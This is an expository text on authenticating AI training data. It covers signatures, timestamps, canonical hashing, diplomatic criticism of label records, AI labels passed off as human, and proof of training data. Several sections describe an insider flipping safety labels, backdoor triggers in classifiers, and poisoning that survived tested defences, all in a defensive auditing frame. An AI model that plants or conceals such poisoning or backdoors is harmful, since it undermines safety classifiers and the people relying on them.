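A digital signature shows who vouches for the data, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Suppose the firm signs a statement that gives the number of records in batch 37 and the root of the batch's hash tree. An insider at the developer could alter a label and recompute every hash, but couldn't produce the firm's signature for the new root.

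This protection ends if someone steals the firm's key. A signature also doesn't prove when it was made, because the firm itself could sign a different root in August and date it May.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered and sewn-in pages make it hard to add an entry later. They first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Such a service could read the documents, lose them, or conspire with a client to give a false date. They solved the first two problems by having the client send only a hash, to which the service adds the time before signing the result and returning it as a certificate. The service doesn't need to store anything.

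Linking the certificates is meant to stop the firm and the service from colluding. Suppose the firm receives certificate 5,001 for the root of batch 37, and another client receives certificate 5,002 a few minutes later. Certificate 5,002 includes the hash from 5,001. If the firm and the service later substitute a different root in certificate 5,001, its hash won't match the one in the certificate the other client already holds. They also can't prepare a certificate for a future date, because it would have to include information from requests that nobody has made yet. Their remaining option is to invent a chain of false certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

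Bayer and colleagues made timestamping more efficient by combining many clients' hashes in one tree and publishing only the root. They suggested printing the root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places would preserve the page on microfilm. Each client would keep its own document and the short list of hashes needed to recompute the printed root from it.

Append-only public logs now serve the same purpose as the newspaper. Sigstore, a signing service for software, records signing events in such a log. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool that can use Sigstore, a user can check a proof that the log contains a given signature. People who save the log's earlier roots can also check that each new version still contains all the old entries, which makes it hard for the operator to change or remove entries unnoticed. The log would also help the labelling firm notice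 a stolen key, because signatures the firm never made would appear under its name.

A timestamp shows that data existed by a certain moment, but the data may be older. Haber and Stornetta therefore regarded it mainly as evidence against back-dating. They noted that if stamping is part of creating the document, the timestamp also shows that the document is not older. A labelling tool could do this by including a hash of the previous record in each new one. To save money, Haber and Stornetta also proposed adding every document's hash to a daily log and having only the log stamped. The log would reveal missing documents as well as altered ones.

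Haber and Stornetta thought routine stamping especially useful for documents that nobody has a reason to alter until long after their creation. Their example is a company that later finds some of its files incriminating but can no longer change them without detection. Training labels fit this description only partly. If labels were stamped in May, an insider who decides in July to weaken the classifier on bank fraud cannot alter them undetected. But a labeller who planned this from the start can enter false labels and let the service stamp them.

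### The ARCHANGEL trial

Archivists have tried out a shared log of this kind in a project called ARCHANGEL (Collomosse, Bui and colleagues, 2018). It began with the concern that people no longer trust an archive on its reputation alone. The researchers showed a prototype to 13 experts from government, commercial and university archives, who saw its main value in proving that records had not changed. The discussion also produced the idea of logging a new hash after every significant step an archivist takes. A developer could do the same after each step in cleaning training data.

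*ARCHANGEL* (Bui, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) then reported a trial for video with the national archives of the United Kingdom, Norway and Estonia. The archives shared a blockchain, a ledger in which new entries need majority approval. Most of the archives would have to conspire to rewrite it, which the researchers considered unlikely among independent nations. The trial did not have this safeguard, because the archives had only three of the seven computers that approved new entries. The other four were there for debugging and control.

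The researchers also needed a new kind of hash, because archives convert old videos to newer formats to keep them playable, and every conversion changes the SHA-256 value. For each video, the researchers trained neural networks to produce hashes that stay nearly the same after a conversion but change if someone alters the content. To test the system, they removed between one and ten seconds of each video or replaced them with noise. It detected 76% of the altered versions of television footage from the 1992 Olympics, 82% for more recent Olympic videos and about 93% for court hearings. It was reliable for changes of around three seconds or more but performed poorly on those under two seconds.

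Such a tolerance would be risky for training data. Two seconds are about 0.06% of an hour-long video, and 32 altered records are about 0.1% of the example dataset, so a text hash with a similar tolerance could miss the changes an auditor most needs to find. ARCHANGEL also does not check whether a video was altered before it arrived.

### Harmless changes that break a hash

Exact hashes have the opposite weakness, because ordinary handling changes them. If an engineer saves the example dataset in another format, shuffles the rows or removes one duplicate, the file's SHA-256 value changes completely, just as it would if someone had altered 32 labels. Smaller differences can also make a check fail. Kunze and colleagues mention that some checksum tools can convert line endings before hashing on Windows, and that some Apple file systems store an accented letter in a file name as two characters,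 which can make a file seem missing when it is in the folder.

Hash checks can cause many false alarms in image datasets. Several large datasets from the early 2020s consist of web links with captions, and the image behind a link can change after the maintainers have collected it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten such datasets and urged their maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every image. Six of the datasets now have them. But when the researchers checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 62% of the available images, including any that a website had merely resized or re-encoded, since that also changes the hash.

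Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two of the ten datasets, both collections of faces, already had hashes before the study. Carlini and colleagues found that, for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them.

A developer who holds the text itself can avoid most false alarms by defining a canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing out a record before hashing it, whatever format the file has. For the example dataset, the rules could be:

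- Write the fields in a fixed order: record number, prompt, label, labeller ID, guideline version, time, batch.
- Use one text encoding, and give all times in UTC.
- Put the length of each field before its content. Otherwise labeller L-17 with guideline 3.2 and labeller L-1 with guideline 73.2 would both produce "L-173.2".
- Leave every character of the prompt as the labeller saw it.

If the program also sorts the records by number before it builds the tree, changing the file format or shuffling the records will not change the root. Removing duplicates will still change the root, but the remaining records keep their hashes, so a program can list exactly which records were removed.

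Whoever carries out a step can explain the remaining changes by signing a statement that links the root before the step to the root after it. The statement should also include the script's hash and settings, and the number of records in and out. In the table, A is the root the firm signed after delivering its last batch, and C is the root of the 12,000 older records.

| Step | Root before | Root after | What the auditor should find |
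|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the firm's 66 files to one table | A | A | The same 33,000 record hashes |
| Apply corrections | A | B | 371 different record hashes, each with a logged event |
| Add the older records | B and C | D | 45,000 record hashes, all of them from B or C |
| Shuffle | D | D | The same record hashes in a new file |

If one step ends with root B and the next begins with a different root, somebody changed the data in between. A statement can also be false, such as when an engineer names one script and runs another. The auditor can check the statement by running the named script on the archived input and comparing the roots. This works well for format conversions and for removing exact duplicates. It works less well if the step used a language model to paraphrase prompts, because a second run may produce different text. The auditor then has to rely on the logs and read the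 records.

### Present practice for AI data

The most complete official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends most of the measures above:

- Check hashes when data is in storage and in transit.
- Sign the original version, and have everyone who revises the data sign their own revision.
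- Keep changes as new entries in a signed, append-only database.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and if it fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

The advice explicitly covers data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses preference pairs. But it is voluntary and doesn't define a canonical form for records. NSA also recommends that the recipient check a new dataset for malicious material as far as possible and sign it on arrival. If the recipient only spot-checks the dataset and misses 32 altered records, it will sign them as authentic.

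The same guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata about who made a file and how they edited it. These credentials follow C2PA, a standard designed mainly for photographs, video and other media. In principle, a C2PA manifest could accompany the file for batch 37 and record that the firm exported it and that a cleaning script changed it. An auditor still couldn't see which of the 500 rows the script changed unless the developer added a hash for each row. NSA also cautions that such metadata does not establish whether the content is true.

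Developers have made more progress with signing models than with signing data. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) presented a free tool that signs AI models of any format and size. That June, the Open Source Security Foundation turned the tool's signature format into a specification, which it describes as a flexible standard for AI workflows (OpenSSF, 2025). According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

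When the tool came out, Google (2025) named signing datasets as a future goal. Three months later, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extended the method to datasets. In September, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published the paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which had the broader aim of tamper-proof metadata records.

The tool works on a folder of files, so the developer of the example dataset could probably already use it to sign the 66 batch files. An auditor would then notice a change to batch 37, but would need a hash tree to find the changed row. Signing only the finished model is not enough, because the signature would still be valid if the developer had trained the model on altered labels.

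### When the cryptography ages

An auditor may want to check training data years after it was used, but hash functions and signature methods weaken as computers improve and mathematicians find new attacks. Haber and Stornetta noted that this does more damage to timestamps than to payments. Payments made before someone breaks a payment system's method remain valid, but a broken hash function casts doubt on all the timestamps already made with it, because a forger might now be able to match a different document to an old timestamp.

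An archive can renew the evidence with a stronger method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed stamping the old certificate again, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. The new stamp has to cover the file and the certificate together, because once someone can produce two files with the same old hash, the certificate fits both, and a new stamp on the certificate alone doesn't show which file existed at the time.

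Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned renewal into an internet standard for archives, some of which have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. It distinguishes two cases:

| What is becoming unsafe | What the archive has to stamp again | Does it need the data? |
|---|---|---|
| The timestamp's signature method or key, or the hash function used to make the timestamp | The old timestamp | No |
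| The hash function used to build the hash tree | The data and all the earlier timestamps | Yes |

A developer might want to delete harmful prompts after training and keep only the hash tree's root as evidence. But as the second case shows, nobody can renew the tree without the prompts when its hash function weakens. An archive can delay this problem by using two hash functions from the start, which BagIt allows with a separate manifest for each.

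On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so a developer can't tell whether its own hashes, signatures or timestamps use an affected one. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies had expected their own move to those standards to be several years away, but now plan to make it in the first half of 2027.

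A developer who doesn't know the algorithms can still hash the data again with a second function, then have the data and the old certificates stamped together under a post-quantum signature. This covers both cases in the table. The NSA recommended quantum-resistant signatures for human-feedback data in May 2025.

Renewal can't repair evidence that was already false. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else may have found them earlier and used them to forge a timestamp, and a new stamp would only preserve the forgery. A full copy at an outside archive avoids this problem because an auditor can compare the data with it directly, without cryptography. The example dataset would take up perhaps ten megabytes, so the developer can easily afford several copies.

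## Examining the records themselves by diplomatic criticism

Many datasets reach an auditor without an early hash or a usable log. The auditor must then judge from the form and content of the records alone whether they are authentic. Scholars of medieval charters have always worked this way, because no one who handled the documents at the time is alive to question.

### Valla and Mabillon

The most famous early case is the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. Somebody probably wrote it in the eighth century, and popes used it to support their political claims, especially in the thirteenth. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery. One of his arguments was that the emperor in the decree acts together with his "satraps", a title for Persian governors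 that Constantine's officials would not have used for Romans. Valla also pointed out that nobody had recorded a pope taking possession of the empire.

The forger wrote in the language of a later time, and a training record can contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose the developer of the example dataset first used the term "impersonation scam" in guideline 3.3, issued in July. If the written reason for a label dated 14 May contains that term, somebody probably wrote the reason later, although L-17 might have used the term independently.

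Valla had exposed one document, but Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, worked out general rules for judging charters in *De re diplomatica* (1681), the book that gave diplomatics its name. In 1675, the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch had argued that many of the Benedictine monasteries' oldest charters were false. His claim mattered beyond scholarship because, as Duranti explains in *Digital Diplomatics* (2008), such documents attested to property rights. Mabillon described what genuine charters of each period looked like, and Papebroch accepted the result. The method was therefore used from the start to clear documents of suspicion as well as to expose forgeries.

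Diplomatic criticism has five main parts:

1. Examine the external elements, such as the parchment, ink, script and seal, which a scholar can judge only on the original.
2. Examine the internal elements, such as the names, titles, date and set phrases, which survive in a copy.
3. Identify the persons involved and ask whether each had the authority to do what the document describes.
4. Reconstruct the procedure by which the office produced such documents, and look for traces of each step.
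5. Compare the document with undoubted ones from the same office and period.

The other parts depend on the fifth, because a strange phrase or a missing seal is suspicious only if the office's other documents from that date look different.

### Duranti's extension to digital records

As Duranti notes, digital records have no originals in Mabillon's sense, because opening one always creates a copy. An auditor therefore has no ink or parchment to examine, but can examine the traces software leaves, such as the way it encodes an apostrophe.

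Duranti names five persons who may take part in making a digital record. For record 18,204, L-17 is the *writer* and the labelling firm is the *author*. The *originator* is whoever holds the account the label came from, the *addressee* is the developer, and the *creator* is the organisation whose archive the record belongs to, here also the developer. Separating the writer from the originator helps an auditor notice when a row lists L-17 as its labeller but came from an engineer's account, a mismatch that needs explaining.

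The auditor first examines the technical system in which the file exists, then decides whether the file holds records at all. Duranti requires an identifiable context, the five persons, an action that the record supports, explicit links to other records, a fixed form and stable content. A closer analysis of trustworthiness makes sense only if all of these are present. A dataset that engineers still overwrite every week would fail this test, so the auditor should ask for a frozen version.

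Duranti warns that a good forgery can look authentic, and so also relies on evidence of custody. Cohen (2015), in *Digital diplomatics and forensics*, suggests that designers of digital systems can deliberately store redundant information, which an examiner can check for consistency and which someone altering the record from inside would find hard to forge consistently. For example, if a record contains a start time, an end time and a duration, anyone who changes one of them has to change another to match.

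### The elements of a training record

Suppose the labelling firm's tool also stores how long each record took to label and a one-sentence reason for each label. Most elements of a charter then have a counterpart in the example dataset.

| Element of a charter | Counterpart | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parchment, ink and script | File format and text encoding | Whether one row has different quotation marks or invisible characters from its neighbours |
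| Set phrases of the office | Guideline version | Whether that version was in force, and whether the label and the reason use its terms |
| Persons and witnesses | Labeller and batch | Whether the firm had assigned the batch to that labeller |
| Date | Time of the label and time taken | Whether anyone could have read the prompt in that time, and whether two of the labeller's records overlap |
| Style of the scribe | Wording typical of the stated source model | Whether the prompt resembles others from the same model version |
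| Reasons given for a grant | Written reason for the label | Whether the reason supports the label |
| Entry in the register | Place in the batch | Whether the number and the time fit the rows before and after |

Preference pairs allow two further checks. The two answers may come from different models, so the auditor can compare each answer's style with its stated source. The auditor can also check that the recorded reason for the preference matches the chosen answer. If someone has swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" fields, both texts are still genuine, but a reason such as "suggests talking to the neighbour first" is now attached to an answer about loud music.

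Style is the hardest element to judge. Duranti mentions work from 2002 that tried to use the formal features of e-mails to identify who wrote them. For prompts that a model wrote, the auditor has an advantage over Mabillon, who could not obtain new charters from a dead king's office for comparison. With the archived model version and its instructions, the developer can generate a thousand new prompts to compare with those in the records. A prompt that a person typed would probably look out of place among them, but one from a similar model might not, and a later paraphrasing step would make the comparison harder.

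### Record 18,204 and an altered twin

In the altered copy, somebody has changed only the label, from "harmful" to "harmless". L-17's written reason is still "Would help a scammer collect PINs."

| Test | Record 18,204 | Altered twin |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Same as the rest of batch 37 | No difference |
| Guideline | Version 3.2 was in force and allows the label "harmful" | No difference, since it also allows "harmless" |
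| Labeller and batch | The firm had assigned this part of batch 37 to L-17 | No difference |
| Time taken | 41 seconds, close to L-17's average | No difference |
| Source model's wording | Resembles the model's other prompts | No difference |
| Label and reason | They agree | **They contradict each other** |
| Place in the batch | 204th of 500, with times that fit the neighbouring rows | No difference |
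| Similar prompts | L-17 marked all 11 other bank-fraud prompts "harmful" | **The only exception among 12** |

Six of the eight tests cannot tell the two apart, because they examine parts of the record that nobody touched. The remaining two tests give the auditor a reason to look further, but they do not prove tampering, because L-17 may have written the right reason and then pressed the wrong button. The firm's copy could show which happened.

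Most published safety datasets do not include written reasons for their labels, so an auditor could only compare a record with similar prompts, and this requires enough similar prompts. If record 18,204 were the only prompt about bank fraud, the auditor could compare it with the guideline and form an opinion on whether the label was wrong, but would have no evidence on whether L-17 had chosen that label.

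An inserted record would fail different tests. It needs a number, a labeller and a time that all fit the existing records. If L-17 finished one record at 10:41:19 and spent 41 seconds on the next, finishing at 10:42:00, a third record dated between them conflicts with both. The encoding and style tests are also more useful for an inserted record, because all of its text is new.

### Three faults that readers found

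Close reading has exposed serious faults in widely used preference data. The three cases below were errors or design weaknesses, not attacks.

The first is the scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing datasets, describes how its staff found it. They sorted the records by the rating of the chosen answer, highest first, read some of them, and noticed that several answers were poor. They then displayed the written critique beside each score. Some answers had a highly negative critique but a score of 10, the highest possible. They soon identified hundreds of such records and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000.

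This is the test of whether a label agrees with its reason, and it worked because the dataset's makers had kept the critiques. Sorting also helped by bringing the suspicious scores to the top. Wu's larger figure, nearly half of all examples, is probably a count of every pair whose preferred answer changed after the correction.

Comparison with other documents revealed the second fault. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, presented 80,000 preference pairs and a reward model trained on them, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's developers, searched for runs of seven or more words shared by the benchmark and the training set. His results, posted by natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, list 673 matches with benchmark prompts. Of these, 233 concerned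 mathematics, 297 concerned programming, and 65 tested whether a model prefers to refuse a dangerous or offensive request.

The overlap came from an older dataset that the Skywork team had mixed in. Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly generated that dataset's prompts from scratch. Lambert called the overlap unintentional and thought it likely that Meta had trained the model on some of the same prompts. If so, the stated origin was true but incomplete, because the model had reproduced text that other people wrote. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports that Skywork then issued a second version. According to 5radar's *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*, a repost of the dataset's description, Skywork removed 4,957 pairs and kept 77,016. Some of the removed pairs may have overlapped only by coincidence, since seven consecutive words can be a stock phrase.

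The third case shows how an auditor can go wrong by ignoring procedure. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). They developed categories by reading 400 conversations, then applied them to a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations that labellers had chosen as the more harmless of two.

| The chosen answer | Share |
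|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The labellers compared two answers and picked out the more harmful one, often when both were bad, so "chosen" means only that they judged an answer the less harmful of the two. They had no explicit guidelines on what counted as harm, and some of their supposedly harmful prompts were harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward. Someone who took "chosen" to mean "harmless" would conclude that 43.7% of these labels were false and might suspect large-scale tampering, but the labels may be authentic. Chehbouni and colleagues object to how people use them, since a model that learns from such pairs may learn to prefer answers that are merely less bad,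 or that fail.

### AI labels sold as human

Some records misidentify who made them. If labeller L-17 pastes each prompt into a chatbot and enters the chatbot's verdict, the ID, time and batch are correct, but the label is not the human judgement that the developer paid for.

In 2023, researchers reran a summarisation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. From keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, and newer ones differ greatly:

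- On Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, keystroke data from 928 people in mid-2025 suggested that about 9% had used AI or had otherwise not written their own answers.
- A comparison of several sites, published in 2026, found signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk.
- According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, another analysis found little sign of chatbots in online surveys, except on Mechanical Turk, where they seemed to have completed 16%.

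The last two figures for Mechanical Turk may differ partly because a person getting help from a chatbot differs from a chatbot completing the survey. All of these studies covered surveys or writing tasks, and none measured workers who choose between "harmful" and "harmless", so the share of AI-generated labels in safety data sold as human-labeled could be higher or lower.

Poor work is not a reliable sign of AI use. In the Prolific data, the participants whose keystrokes looked suspicious did better than the others, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Speed may not be a reliable sign either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its 410 annotators labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. Describing these labels as "human" would be accurate about who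 entered them but misleading about whose judgement they reflected.

Testing a model against labels that its own suggestions influenced can make the model look better than it is. In one study, this raised the model's score on some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Keystroke records are useful only where labellers write something. For bare labels, an auditor could compare each labeller's choices with a model's. Suppose the firm's human labellers agree with M-01 on 88% of prompts. A labeller who handled 500 prompts should then agree on about 440, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than 15. If L-29 agrees on 490, chance is an unlikely explanation. L-29 may have used M-01, but the labelling tool may also have displayed M-01's suggestions, or L-29 may follow the guideline more closely than the others. The comparison might also miss a labeller who used a different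 model. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) develops a broader test of whether AI labels can pass for human ones, based on how closely they match human reasoning as well as how often they are correct.

The distinction also changes what the auditor has to ask. Duranti describes how experts in digital evidence separate records that store a person's statement from records that a program generated. For the first kind, the question is whether the person was truthful and accurate, and for the second, whether the program worked properly. Failing to disclose that an AI produced a label leads the auditor to check L-17's training and working hours, when the relevant facts are the model's version and instructions.

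### Reading the data through a model

Checking 33,000 reasons against 33,000 labels for contradictions by hand is impractical. Researchers have developed statistical methods that look for the same kind of contradiction, and some of these methods examine what a model has learned from the records instead of the text.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used the inside of a reward model to find suspect preference pairs. They trained the reward model on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break its internal activity into 16,384 features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. By comparing how strongly each feature responded to chosen and rejected answers, and asking GPT-4o to rate the features that differed most, they arrived at 32 that concerned safety. Each pair then receives a score:

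score = Φ(chosen) / length of chosen − Φ(rejected) / length of rejected

Φ is the total strength of the features linked to safe answers minus that of the features linked to unsafe ones, and length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose Φ is 12 for a chosen answer of 20 tokens and −5 for a rejected answer of 10. The score is 12/20 − (−5/10) = 1.1. Swapping the chosen and rejected fields would change the score to −1.1 and move the pair from the top of the list towards the bottom, where the auditor looks first.

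Shi and colleagues tested whether the lowest-scoring pairs were actually bad by removing some and training again. Removing 4% raised the smaller model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.30 to 94.20 and the larger model's from 94.86 to 96.46. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave 92.97 and 94.32. Removing more than 4% helped less, which they attributed to the loss of rare but valid pairs.

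These gains are modest and concern ordinary noise. They also do not show how many of the roughly 4,000 removed pairs were wrong, because a model can improve even if many of them were fine. Detecting tampering is a further difficulty because the score comes from a reward model trained on the data under examination, so alterations might distort the features meant to expose them. An auditor could reduce this risk by using a model trained on older data with a better-documented history.

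In the same work, the number of altered labels was a poor guide to the harm they caused. Reversing 5% of the labels at random left the smaller model's safety score almost unchanged, at 92.84, but reversing a deliberately chosen 0.5%, about 510 pairs, lowered it to 83.11. The model's score for ordinary chat barely changed in the second case, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the drop in safety.

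Influence methods start from a fault in the trained model and look for the records that caused it. The direct way would be to leave out one record, train again and see whether the fault shrinks, but for the example dataset this would take 33,000 training runs. Influence methods estimate the effect from the slopes of the loss. In the simplest version, one training step on a record changes the loss on a test prompt by about

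−η × (slopes for the test prompt) · (slopes for the record)

Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose the finished classifier gives a new, clearly harmful bank-fraud prompt only a 0.4 probability of being harmful. In a simple classifier, the slopes are the prompt's features multiplied by p − y, the probability minus the correct label. Here, p − y is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Suppose also that the classifier gives record 18,204 a probability of 0.9, the features of the two prompts overlap by 1, and η is 0.1.

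| | p − y for the record | Change in loss on the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original, "harmful" (y = 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 × (−0.6) × (−0.1) = −0.006 |
| Altered twin, "harmless" (y = 0) | 0.9 | −0.1 × (−0.6) × 0.9 = +0.054 |

The original helps slightly and the twin does nine times as much harm, so the twin would rank high on a list of suspect records, but an honest mistake by L-17 would rank just as high. The auditor also needs a prompt on which the model fails. For a backdoor, that prompt must contain the attacker's chosen feature.

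In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender who has the model but not its training data could find that feature. They built roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained clean models for comparison. In the simplest and most successful test, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted one, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted token ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. More elaborate gradient-based searches never found it.

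An auditor should expect worse results in practice, because the test's list of candidates always included the planted token. The test also produced false alarms on models that were easy to mislead. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so a token's ranking first was not evidence that it had been planted. Also measuring the model's internals removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the planted tokens. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that it is a warning sign if almost anything can mislead a model.

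If such a test turned up a suspicious word, an auditor with the training data could search for the records that contain it and check who labelled each one, when, and the reason given. A few dozen records could all be read closely.

### Which forgeries the method can catch

Diplomatic criticism works best when someone has changed only part of a record, or has inserted records without knowing how the genuine ones were made. It can expose a label that contradicts its reason, a term from a guideline issued after the record's date, or a labeller who seems to have judged two prompts at once. Gaps in the numbering can reveal removed records. The method is much weaker if the labeller lied from the start, because the label, the reason and the time then all come from the right person and agree with one another. In that case, the auditor can only compare the labeller's labels with those other labellers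 gave to similar prompts.

Reading the records may not reveal some kinds of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. It is related to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, and most of the test datasets were entirely poisoned, so the result is more worrying when a developer takes a whole dataset from one supplier than when an attacker poisons a few dozen records. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the trained model. Provenance can help even when the text looks clean, because a developer who stops trusting a source can remove everything that came from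 it.

False alarms limit the method in practice, and their rate is often unknown. One word-count filter in the Phantom Transfer tests was set to flag 5% of an ordinary dataset, which would be 1,650 records in the example dataset. Removing the lowest-scoring 4%, as in the SAFER experiment, would remove 1,320 records. Even if either set included all 32 altered records, about 98% of the set would be unaltered.

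Combining tests reduces this problem but has a drawback. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of altered records and wrongly flag 2% of unaltered ones, and their errors are independent.

| | Altered records flagged, out of 32 | Others flagged | Share of flagged records that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | about 26 | about 659 | 4% |
| Both tests | about 20 | about 13 | 61% |

An auditor can investigate 33 records in a morning, but would miss 12 of the altered ones. Real errors are also not independent, because a tired labeller may work too fast, write careless reasons and press the wrong button in the same hour. Unaltered records will therefore fail several tests together more often than the table shows. The auditor can measure how often by running the tests on a batch whose labels match the firm's copy, just as Mabillon first had to learn what genuine charters looked like.

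## Checking that the model was trained on the archived data

Suppose the developer of the example dataset logs every correction and archives the finished 33,000 records on 30 June. The hashes match, the receipts are complete, and a close reading finds nothing odd. On 2 July, an insider starts the training job with a different file, in which 32 "harmful" labels have been changed to "harmless". In October, an auditor could repeat every check on the archived dataset and they would all pass, even though the developer's classifier was trained on the other file.

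The auditor needs evidence that links a particular model to a particular dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that provenance can establish which datasets were eligible for training, but showing which records the developer actually used requires further proof. That proof can come from re-running the training or from a signed record that the training system makes as it runs.

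### Proof of learning and proof of training data

Checking a model by re-running its training began as a way for owners to prove that they had done the work of training it, for example after a theft (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, *Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). During training, the owner saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and logs which records the model trained on between them. A verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results. The method is meant to make faking such a log at least as expensive as honest training. This deters a thief who wants to save money, but a developer with something to hide might be willing to pay more.

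Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. No feasible amount of computing should allow a developer to pass off one dataset as another. Their proposal has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every record and computes a random seed from all the hashes and a number of its own choice. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the records.
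2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed, tests every segment between two checkpoints for traces of the claimed data, and re-runs a few segments.

Because of the first step, changing one character in one record produces a completely different order. If a developer trained on one file and later presents another, the checkpoints will probably not fit the order the second file requires. Someone could still train on different records in the required order, so the auditor also has to test the checkpoints.

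The test for traces relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits the records it has just seen better than similar ones it has not seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on the record

Suppose the average loss on held-out records stays at 0.30, while the loss on record 18,204 falls from 0.30 to 0.12 between two checkpoints. The record's memorisation, measured as the gap between the two losses, rises from 0 to 0.18, which suggests that the developer trained on it during that segment of training. One record is weak evidence, so the auditor tests a sample of records from each segment.

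Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models, with up to 1 billion parameters. On average, memorisation peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had seen the data. They then simulated several false reports:

| False report | Result |
|---|---|
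| Two different runs joined and presented as one | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no trace of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The expected traces are missing |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out | The test for traces distinguishes all three from an honest segment |
| Undeclared data added to a segment (5% or 50%) | The test for traces shows nothing, but the weights change unusually far, and re-running the segment confirms the addition |

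With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests cost about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting re-runs.

The last row of the table is the important one for poisoning, because an auditor cannot look for traces of records that nobody has declared. The smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment, whereas 32 records are about 0.1% of the example dataset. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions and cannot detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the data is not known in advance, so it could cover a reward model but not the language model that a developer then trains with it.

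### Numerical differences between machines

Re-running works best if the auditor gets exactly the same numbers as the developer, but the numbers often differ even when both are honest. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition matters. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different types of GPU, the chips on which developers train most models, add numbers in different orders, and the rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps.

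Both Jia and colleagues and Choi and colleagues therefore accept results that are close enough, which may let small changes to the data go undetected. The simplest way to avoid this is to use the same type of GPU and the same software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) got identical weights this way in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, after switching off a feature that picks the fastest calculation method at run time. With a different GPU, small differences remained.

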